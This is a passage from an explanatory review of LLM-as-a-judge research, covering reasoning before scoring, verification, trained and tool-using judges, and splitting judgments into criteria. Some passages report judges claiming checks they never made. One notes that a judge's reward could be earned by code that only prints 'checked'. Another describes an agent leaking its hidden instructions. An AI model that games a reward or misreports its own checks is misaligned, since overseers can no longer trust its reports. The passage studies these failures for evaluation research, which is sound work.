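| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The answers tie on their most likely score, but A has the higher mean because the judge gave A a higher chance of a 5 and B a higher chance of a 3.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score, across four judges, several formats and two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, mainly because it breaks ties. When the judges scored answers separately on a nine-point scale with no explanation, the most likely scores tied in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the mean picked the better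 answer about 70% of the time.

They then asked each judge for a brief explanation before the score. Accuracy on RewardBench, with answers scored separately and ties worth half a point, was as follows:

| Judge | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, bare | Mean, explanation first | Mean, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
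| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when the most likely score was used and 6.5 points when the mean score was used. For GPT-4o, the differences were small and went in opposite directions. Across both formats, scoring answers separately and scoring two together, the mean score without an explanation won 30 of 40 comparisons.

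Wang and colleagues think the explanation does harm by making the judge commit too early. The probability of a score y for an answer x is an average over all the explanations s that the judge might write:

P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

Once the judge has written an explanation, its score probabilities are conditional on that explanation. In the example above, suppose the explanation adds no information and only commits the judge to a single score, with the same chances as before. A then beats B 45% of the time, loses 13% of the time and ties 42% of the time, whereas comparing mean scores without an explanation picks A every time. Measured score distributions also narrowed after an explanation. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

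If this account is right, a judge could recover the lost spread by writing several explanations and averaging the scores, but Wang and colleagues did not try this. They also used only one prompt for each format, so a better reasoning prompt might have done less damage.

Explaining first also lowered Llama's accuracy on mathematics and code, where thinking had helped Qwen3 most. Using the mean, Llama's accuracy was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without one. A brief explanation from a model like Llama may describe the two solutions without working through either. The answer-format shortcut in RewardBench's mathematics pairs may also have raised accuracy when Llama gave no explanation.

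By contrast, explaining first helped the smaller models when the judge had to name the better of two answers without scoring them. It raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% with the mean. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on human-labelled conversations, far below chance, when it didn't explain first. GPT-4o was still slightly better on RewardBench without an explanation, at 90.5% against 88.6%. Comparing two long texts in a single step is probably too hard for a small model, so it gains more from writing an explanation than it loses in information from its probabilities. Scoring each answer in the same reply gave much of the same benefit, since the first score acts as an intermediate step.

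GPT-4o also ranked longer lists more accurately without written steps. On RM-Bench, its accuracy was 69.9% when it ranked the answers directly and 62.4% when it first wrote out every pairwise preference.

### Training a judge to reason and to predict a number

Wang and colleagues worked with models as they found them, which leaves open whether training could keep the benefit of reasoning without losing the information in the probabilities. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained a judge to do both. Ordinary fine-tuning treats scores as unrelated words, so if the right score is 1, a judge that favours 5 receives the same penalty as one that favours 2. TRACT has the judge write its reasoning ŝ, takes the mean of the score probabilities that follow, and penalises the squared distance from the true score y*:

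ŷ = Σ y · P(y | x, ŝ)

loss = λ(ŷ − y*)² − log P(ŝ, y* | x)

The first term of the loss trains the number and the second trains the text, and λ sets the balance between them. Chiang and colleagues also trained judges without reasoning and judges with the ordinary loss, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The figures are average correlations with the reference scores on four test sets, for judges built on Mistral-7B:

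| | No reasoning | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, most likely score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Squared-error training, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped by 0.069 with ordinary training and by 0.027 with squared-error training. Squared-error training, which treats the score as a number, helped more, by 0.135 without reasoning and 0.093 with it. Anyone who compared only the judge that had both changes with the judge that had neither could have credited reasoning with a gain that came mostly from squared-error training.

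The average also includes a loss. With ordinary training, reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.890 to 0.872 on the test set most similar to the training data, but raised it from 0.279 to 0.480 on a set of multi-turn conversations.

The source of the reasoning also mattered. TRACT first trains a judge on reasoning written by GPT-4. It then has that judge write new reasoning for the same examples, pairs this with the original scores, and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the result. Without the second stage, the average correlation fell by 0.094 to about 0.556, below the 0.623 of the squared-error judge that did not reason. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training, where the judge learned to score after GPT-4's reasoning, and testing, where it had to score after its own.

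### Whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier

When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge kept its verdict in 83.36% of cases without thinking and 91.27% with thinking. Most of the improvement came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose from 76.44% to 96.40%, while on ordinary chat it stayed at 95.25%. Thinking also made the judge less likely to change its verdict when they padded the worse answer with extra words or claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. However, thinking lowered consistency from 85.68% to 83.69% on difficult chat when the prompt named the supposed source of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

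Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a smaller benefit. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each and no human labels. It measures the share of answer pairs for which swapping the order changes the judge's preference. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. This second measure catches a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six.

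Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges tested on SAGE, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Deeper reasoning helped only slightly. Having the judge first write its own rubric for the question helped more, reducing order-related inconsistency by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues think judges are inconsistent because they apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. That would explain why reasoning more about each pair helps less than setting a standard in advance. SAGE measures stability rather than accuracy, but its scores correlated strongly with accuracy on RewardBench 2 across thirteen judges.

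Brief explanations may even make judges less steady. Wang and colleagues found that severe position bias became more common when judges explained themselves first.

### Other explanations for the gains

A thinking judge uses more computation, so some of its advantage might come from the computation rather than the reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues partly tested this by having the non-thinking 4-billion-parameter judge attempt each case several times and combining the verdicts. This tripled the computation and raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, whereas thinking raised it by 10.5 points with less total computation. Repeating quick judgments is therefore a poor substitute for thinking, although a stricter test would replace the reasoning with filler of the same length.

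Richer prompts closed more of the gap. Seven worked examples added 4.5 points, and a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2, though this doesn't count the computation needed to write the answer. On safety, a rubric beat thinking, scoring 95.34% against 87.70% for the 4-billion-parameter judge and 84.46% against 71.69% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The rubrics described a proper refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests too often, a policy the judge couldn't get from reasoning alone. The rubric did not help the smallest judge, whose safety score fell to 43.99%.

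How a verdict is read from the judge's output can matter as much as the reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama explained itself and then chose between "better", "worse" and "equal", with the two responses shown in both orders. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two, but 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first, even though the judge had written the same text. Both Qwen3 studies used only the printed verdict, so they don't show how far averaging would have closed the gap between the non-thinking judge and the thinking one.

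A ceiling effect explains some, but not all, of the differences between categories. The 4-billion-parameter judge already scored 95.11% on ordinary chat without thinking, so it had little room to improve. Thinking removed 20% of its errors in ordinary chat, 22% in safety, 47% in difficult chat and 83% in mathematics and code. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored only 71.59% on safety without thinking, yet thinking raised its score by just a tenth of a point.

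### When reasoning is worth having

Reasoning helps most when it can reveal something the judge's first impression would miss, such as a miscounted factor or an answer to the wrong question. The judge must also be capable of that reasoning, and the best evidence comes from models trained to reason at length. A brief explanation mainly helps small models that have to choose between two answers in one step.

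Reasoning makes little difference when the judge would reach the same verdict without it, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge did in about 95% of ordinary chat pairs. It also helps little when the judge lacks a fact or policy it needs. It can make verdicts worse when a short explanation replaces a graded judgment with a single score, or when training teaches the judge to rely on another model's reasoning.

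How far this applies to the largest current models is less certain. The thinking-mode comparisons only cover models up to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest judge in the tests of brief explanations was GPT-4o, from 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that picking the better mode for each case helped less as models grew, because larger judges were already more accurate without thinking. The gap between judging with and without thinking could widen again on harder cases.

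Because the benefit of reasoning varies by case, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the question and answers whether reasoning was worth the extra compute. They tested it on two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to reason. Never reasoning gave 67.32% accuracy, while always reasoning gave 79.93% and used 4.12 times as much compute. The network reached 80.41% with 2.45 times the compute of never reasoning, and switching reasoning on at random gave 74.99% with 2.88 times. They also asked the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to think, and the judges answered yes more than 99% of the time.

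## Verification: checking an answer instead of asserting that it is right

The cubic equation in the appendix to *JudgeLRM*, x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, shows how easily a text can claim the result of a check that nobody made. The two candidate answers were x = 2 and x = 0. The explanation that Chen and colleagues published with them called x = 2 correct, but substituting 2 gives

2³ − 4(2²) + 6(2) − 24 = 8 − 16 + 12 − 24 = −20

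whereas a solution would give 0. The other answer, x = 0, gives −24. The equation factors into (x − 4)(x² + 6) = 0, so its only real solution is x = 4. All three human annotators gave the pair the same label, apparently a tie, which makes sense for two wrong answers.

The model that wrote the explanation correctly said that substitution was an easy way to check the answer, but it showed no working and reported the wrong result for that check. It was rating how much reasoning the comparison needed, not giving a verdict, but a judge can make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues used the example to show that judging a mathematics problem can take little reasoning, but a judge still has to do the one line of arithmetic this problem needs.

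### Four ways to check an answer

A judge can solve the problem afresh, check each step of the candidate's working, compare the answer with a reference, or run a calculation or count that tests the answer directly. The methods require different knowledge:

| Method | Applied to x = 2 | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solving afresh | Factor the equation, find 4, and see that 2 is different | The ability to solve the problem |
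| Checking each step | Test each line of the working (this answer has none) | The ability to tell whether each step follows, and whether the working fits the question |
| Comparing with a reference | See that 2 differs from a supplied answer of 4 | A correct reference, and the ability to tell when two answers mean the same thing |
| Calculating or counting, with or without a tool | Substitute 2 and get −20 | Knowledge of which calculation would settle the matter |

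Substitution is the easiest check here because a judge can do it without knowing how to solve a cubic. Substituting 4 would show that 4 is a solution, but it would not rule out other real solutions.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of step checking. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. He also takes Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate solution prices the pair at $10 × 80% = $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42, when he actually saves $34. A scalar verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A verifier that wrote out its checks recalculated the price as $20 × 0.8 = $16 and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

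To catch the mistake, the judge had to notice the word "each" and redo one step. Checking steps therefore involves a good deal of solving, although the candidate answer already lays out the steps to follow. A calculator alone would not have helped, because a judge that misread the question the same way could run 10 × 0.8 through a program and confirm the wrong price.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

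People often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it, and in some fields it is. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions factoring, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right, and the design of fast algorithms, where running the code shows how fast it is. In both cases, someone can apply a mechanical test without knowing how the answer was found.

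Language models often lack such a test or fail to use it. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compared how accurately models from several families solved tasks with how accurately they verified solutions to them. The tasks were multiple-choice reasoning, programming, and multi-step problems. Models were often worse at verifying than at solving in all three areas. They accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. A rubric with explicit criteria improved their accuracy.

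This result is stranger than it may look. Take questions with a single right answer, and suppose that a judge solves each one before it sees the candidate's answer, then accepts the candidate only if the two match. If the judge solves a share p of the questions, and its wrong answers match the candidate's wrong answers a share s of the time, then

share of right answers accepted = p

share of wrong answers rejected = 1 − (1 − p)s

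A judge that solves each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own will accept right answers and reject wrong ones at least as often as it solves the questions correctly. For example, a judge that solves 80% of the questions and repeats the candidate's mistake half the time it is wrong would accept 80% of right answers and reject 90% of wrong ones. So a model that verifies such answers less accurately than it solves the questions is failing to use an ability it has. Zheng and colleagues saw this in 2023, when GPT-4 misgraded a problem that it could solve alone. The argument does not apply to programming, where two correct programs can look quite different.

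The choice of judge also matters, because the share s in the formula is high when the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers were biased towards accepting solutions that resembled their own, and recommends choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver. It also advises against using strong reasoning models to check their own work, since they gain little from it. Mathematics and logic were easier to verify than questions that depend on recalling facts. This makes sense, because a judge can recalculate a sum but cannot work out a date it does not know by rereading the answer.

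To measure what makes verification succeed or fail, Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then judged a solution correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer. Zhou and colleagues counted correct solutions accepted separately from incorrect solutions rejected, which matters because a judge that accepts everything gets a perfect score on the first count without rejecting a single wrong solution.

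The main effect of problem difficulty was that verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems. Case studies suggest this happened partly because verifiers often wrote their own solution for comparison, and that solution was more likely to be wrong when the problem was hard. Solving the problem again is therefore a less reliable check on hard problems, where an independent check would be most useful.

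The solver's strength mainly affected whether verifiers caught errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues limited the comparison to problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the strong model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. In the cases they examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

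The difference affects how far a judge's approval can be trusted. Suppose that half of the solutions are wrong and that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of the right ones (both numbers are invented). A solution by Llama-3.1-8B that the judge accepts then has a 75% chance of being right. An accepted solution by Qwen3-32B has a 53% chance, only slightly above the 50% chance it had before the check.

Using a stronger verifier helped only in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that solved more problems also verified more accurately. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made little difference on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or when the solver was strong. These verifiers date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest current models can surely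 solve many of the problems that defeated them. But current models also produce the answers that need judging, so the gap in ability between solver and verifier may not have widened.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

A judge that cannot solve a problem might still recognise a good answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 questions that finance professionals wrote from scratch and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered every question, and people marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the answers to them.

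One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the year to 31 December 2023. The lease starts on 1 April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 each in two later payments. The accounting rule allows the company to spread the total evenly, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months. An answer that recorded only the $3,000 already paid would contain no arithmetical mistake, so a judge that didn't know the rule could confirm every number and still miss the error.

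Five of the models then acted as judges. They were given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, reasoned in writing, and tried to pick the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and took a majority vote over five attempts. They tested the judges with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table gives agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

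| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
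| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all of these judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. This comparison alone does not prove that missing knowledge was the cause, since questions that are hard to answer may also be hard to judge for other reasons. The human references are stronger evidence, because they raised GPT-4o from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same pairs of answers, which shows that it could compare answers once it had a reference.

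The column for the judge's own answer tests the common advice to have a judge solve the problem before grading it. Zheng and colleagues had used such prompts for mathematics. Here the method helped judges that had the right answer, but none of the five improved on pairs from questions it had answered wrongly. GPT-4o's fall from 0.30 to 0.16 suggests that the method can also do harm, though the margins of error overlap slightly. When the judges graded one answer at a time, two of the five improved on questions they had answered wrongly, but again the margins were wide.

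Further tests examined why the human references helped. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers (which people had confirmed were right), and 0.46 with no reference. A reference for an unrelated question gave about the same result as no reference, at 0.50, so extra text in the prompt does not explain the gain. A reference that people had edited to contain a mistake lowered kappa to 0.21. Whether the reference is right matters more than who wrote it.

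Model-written references are therefore risky when nobody checks them. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark's questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. The same risk applies to the judges trained in *J1*, which learned to write their own references. The finance professionals took about an hour to write a question and a verified answer. Checking a model-drafted reference should usually take less time, and these results suggest that it works nearly as well.

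Even with a reference to compare against, a judge can assert that an answer matches without properly checking. When the references were deliberately wrong, judges still passed some answers that conflicted with them. Occasionally the judge had spotted the mistake in the reference and overruled it, but in most cases it had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the reference and the answer agreed when they did not.

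### Judges swayed by a candidate's reasoning

Many models now write long reasoning before they answer, and a judge that reads it has more to check. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges decide whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. They took 500 questions from each of four sets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

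Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 23.2% of the short factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that each judge accepted and the percentage of its right answers that the judge rejected, calculated from the published results. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

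| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost any answer that came with reasoning. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did become more accurate overall. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the right answers after reading the reasoning. Most of the answers in this set were wrong, so a judge could become more accurate just by rejecting more of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time, so a judge could become more accurate by accepting more answers. The weak judge's accuracy there rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but it accepted 99%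 of answers, and accepting every answer would have scored 94%.

A persuasive enough model could mislead every judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, all the judges accepted more of them after reading its reasoning. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that the errors of strong models are harder to catch.

Tu and colleagues then kept the answers the same but added four true, irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. 44.8% of the answers were right. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of all the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% with the irrelevant statements at the start, and 39.2% with them at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from accepting 24.4% to 1.0% when the statements came first, so it must have rejected nearly every right answer.

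Making the inserted statements false had a less regular effect. When the statements came first, GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers if one of the four was false and 23.4% if all four were. If the judges had been checking claims, they should have rejected more answers when more of the statements were false, but they seem to have reacted mostly to whether the reasoning flowed.

The judges in this study gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Writing out a check might have protected them, but probably not fully, since Zhou and colleagues' verifiers wrote out their reasoning and still accepted most of the strong models' mistakes. A judge could also solve the question before seeing the candidate's reasoning, which would at least keep its own attempt independent.

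### Training judges to check

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues wanted verifiers that reasoned about each solution, at a time when most trained verifiers produced only a number. They fine-tuned language models to go through a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". For a more stable score, the verifier writes several rationales, usually 32, and averages the results:

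score = (1/K) Σₖ P(Yes | problem, solution, rationale k)

Averaging over several rationales keeps some of the graded information that a judge loses when it commits to a single explanation.

The verifier learned from example rationales written by a model. Selecting rationales only by whether they reach the right verdict keeps many poor ones, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore showed the model a reference solution while it wrote the examples, which made errors easier to find. The verifier itself never saw a reference solution, in training or in use.

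In tests of the method, each verifier chose the best solution to each problem from the same several candidates, so any difference in results came from the verifier. With candidates from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The same kind of verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised the share of much harder competition problems solved from 28% to 44.6%.

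The starting figures are apparently for the solver without any verifier, so these gains include what any competent verifier would add. The trained verifiers also outperformed scalar verifiers and a model that was only prompted to judge. This comparison is better evidence for written checks, though the advantage over scalar verifiers comes partly from the extra computation needed to write 32 rationales. The checks also didn't reliably catch errors. In one competition problem, a solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The published rationale identifies the mistake, but the average score was 0.438, so a fair number of the other rationales probably missed it.

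A program can do such algebra exactly. Several groups had prompted judges to use tools such as code and web search, with gains that depended on the task. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to decide when to use a tool. Their TIR-Judge writes reasoning and Python code, reads the output, and continues until it reaches a verdict. It can use code to recalculate a sum or count the words in an answer with a word limit.

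They trained it on about 26,000 sets of preferred and rejected answers with a variant of GRPO. The reward is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × I)

where R_c is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. I is 1 if the output follows the required format, all the code runs without errors and the judge uses the tool no more than three times. Otherwise I is 0. A right verdict with clean code earns 1, a right verdict with a crash earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On prompts about safety and general helpfulness, the judge earns the full reward only if it does not use the tool, because there is usually nothing to compute.

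On seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when comparing pairs. Xu and colleagues also compared two ways to start training. One version first learned from about 10,000 examples by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, using only those that ended in the right verdict. The other learned only from its own successful attempts. It did about as well overall and was 1.2% better at the 4-billion-parameter size, so a judge can learn to use code without imitating a stronger model.

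The comparison with text-only judges does not isolate the effect of the tool, because judges from different groups also differ in training data and starting models. A better control would be to train the same model on the same answers without access to code. The reward also does not measure whether the code tests anything relevant. If the verdict is right, a program that prints "checked" gets the same reward as one that substitutes x = 2 into the cubic and returns −20, because both run without errors.

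## Decomposition: splitting one judgment into smaller questions

A judge that can run code still has to decide what to check. Decomposition can help with that, but the term covers three practices: splitting the answer into claims, quality into criteria, and judging into planned steps. These catch different errors, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do.

### Claims, criteria and plans

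A test item from Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) illustrates the difference. The question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the candidate answer is 28 July 1923. The reference answer has the same date but adds that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The smaller questions in this table are invented:

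| What the judge splits | Smaller questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, into claims | Does the reference support "construction started on 28 July 1923"? | Yes, so the answer passes |
| Quality, into criteria | Is the date correct? Does the answer cover the whole reference? Does it add anything unsupported? | Yes, no, no, so the answer is incomplete |
| The work, into steps | Decide whether the question asks about the arch. Find the date that matters. Compare it with the answer. | The question asks only when construction started, so the answer passes |

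Claude Opus 4.6 judged this item "supported" when it split the answer into claims, but "partially supported" when it used an overall rubric that mentioned completeness. Splitting an answer into claims can miss omissions because the list only includes what the answer says.

Results also depend on how finely the judge splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" as an example of too little splitting. As a single claim it is false, so the share of true claims is 0%. If the judge splits it into "Babbage was French" and "Babbage was a mathematician", the share rises to 50%.

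The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) distinguishes between splitting quality into broad dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and splitting it further into yes-or-no items. Specific items make judges agree more. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, replacing scores on broad dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between different LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82. However, judges that agree could still share the same mistakes.

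### The arithmetic of combining parts

Suppose a judge makes ten independent checks, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose a judge makes ten checks, each 95% accurate with independent errors, and an answer must pass all of them. A flawless answer then passes only 60% of the time. An answer with one flaw passes only if the judge misses the flaw and gets the other nine checks right, which happens about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹). With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 78% of the time, so a single overall verdict with 80% accuracy would be better. For flawless answers to pass 95% of the time, each check would have to be about 99.5% accurate.

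Averaging the same ten checks is much less sensitive to errors, since one mistake moves the score by only a tenth. Suppose one answer truly meets nine of ten criteria and another meets seven. Adding up the judge's verdicts puts the better answer ahead about 92% of the time, produces a tie 7% of the time, and puts the worse answer ahead about 1% of the time.

These figures assume independent errors, but a judge that misreads the answer may get several checks wrong at once. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chance that all ten checks are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Averaging also helps less when errors occur together, because fewer of them cancel out.

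Averaging has another weakness, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. The usual score is a weighted share of the criteria met:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, assumed positive. An answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easy ones. With equal weights, an answer that gets the bridge's date wrong but meets the other nine criteria, all about style, would score 0.9. One remedy is to group the critical criteria and give credit only if the answer meets all of them.

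*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative in which the judge sees the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives one overall score. The choice matters when the score is used as a training reward. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), scoring each criterion separately led the trained model to write answers about twice as long. For ordinary judging, adjusting the criteria's weights seems to matter little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdict on each one fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. A simple weighted average did best with one model, and a more elaborate scheme gained only 0.27 points with another.

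Splitting is therefore worthwhile when the smaller questions are easy enough to make up for the extra chances of error. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example of this. A compound claim says that a gene variant called APOE4 increases two processes in neurons, "causing" certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports the first two parts and contradicts the third. The checker accepted the claim as a whole, but rejected the third part when it was given separately.

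Splitting does not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts each and required a source document to support all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, but the cost rose two- to fourfold. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label. When labels were noisy and evidence wasn't matched to the parts, splitting could make no difference or make verdicts worse.

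### How accurately judges check one criterion

The 95% in the arithmetic is close to what the best judges achieve on some real tasks. RuVerBench, introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent's work meets a single criterion. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools. The benchmark covers research reports and records of coding sessions. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4%, and rechecked the rest.

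Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything gets 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria to check | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
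| Chance that ten verdicts are all right, at the best judge's rate | 58% | 33% |

The last row is calculated assuming that errors are independent and that judges are equally accurate on met and unmet criteria. The best judges match human annotators on reports and come close on coding, but a rule that required all ten verdicts to be right would usually fail on coding sessions. The benchmark may also overstate the judges' accuracy, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and those that combined several conditions, which rubrics in everyday use often contain.

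In one example, an agent has hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, citing the rule. The rubric's criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge instead considered whether the agent had kept the key secret and answered yes, even though the agent had revealed its instructions by citing the rule.

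Peng and colleagues found that judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion or by adding requirements it didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding sessions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to overlook missing steps. The three judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, so the mistakes didn't come mainly from a shared set of hard items.

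Checking several criteria in one call saves computation, but it can cancel the benefit of splitting. On a 20% sample of the coding items, all six judges lost accuracy when a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes in accuracy were small and mixed. Keeping several questions separate is probably harder when the evidence for each is scattered through a very long record.

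Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote helped, though most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered the stronger Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that helps one judge may therefore need testing again on another.

### Splitting the answer or using one rubric

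Judges that split answers into parts often get more detailed instructions than the judges they are compared with, and that extra detail could explain their advantage. Zhang compared the approaches using the same judge models, the same material and similarly detailed instructions. Each judge received a question, a reference and a candidate answer, and decided in a single call whether the reference supported the answer fully, partially or not at all.

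One version of the judge listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference. Another was told not to split the answer and used a single rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style. Zhang also tested a version that split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, and one that split both the answer and the reference.

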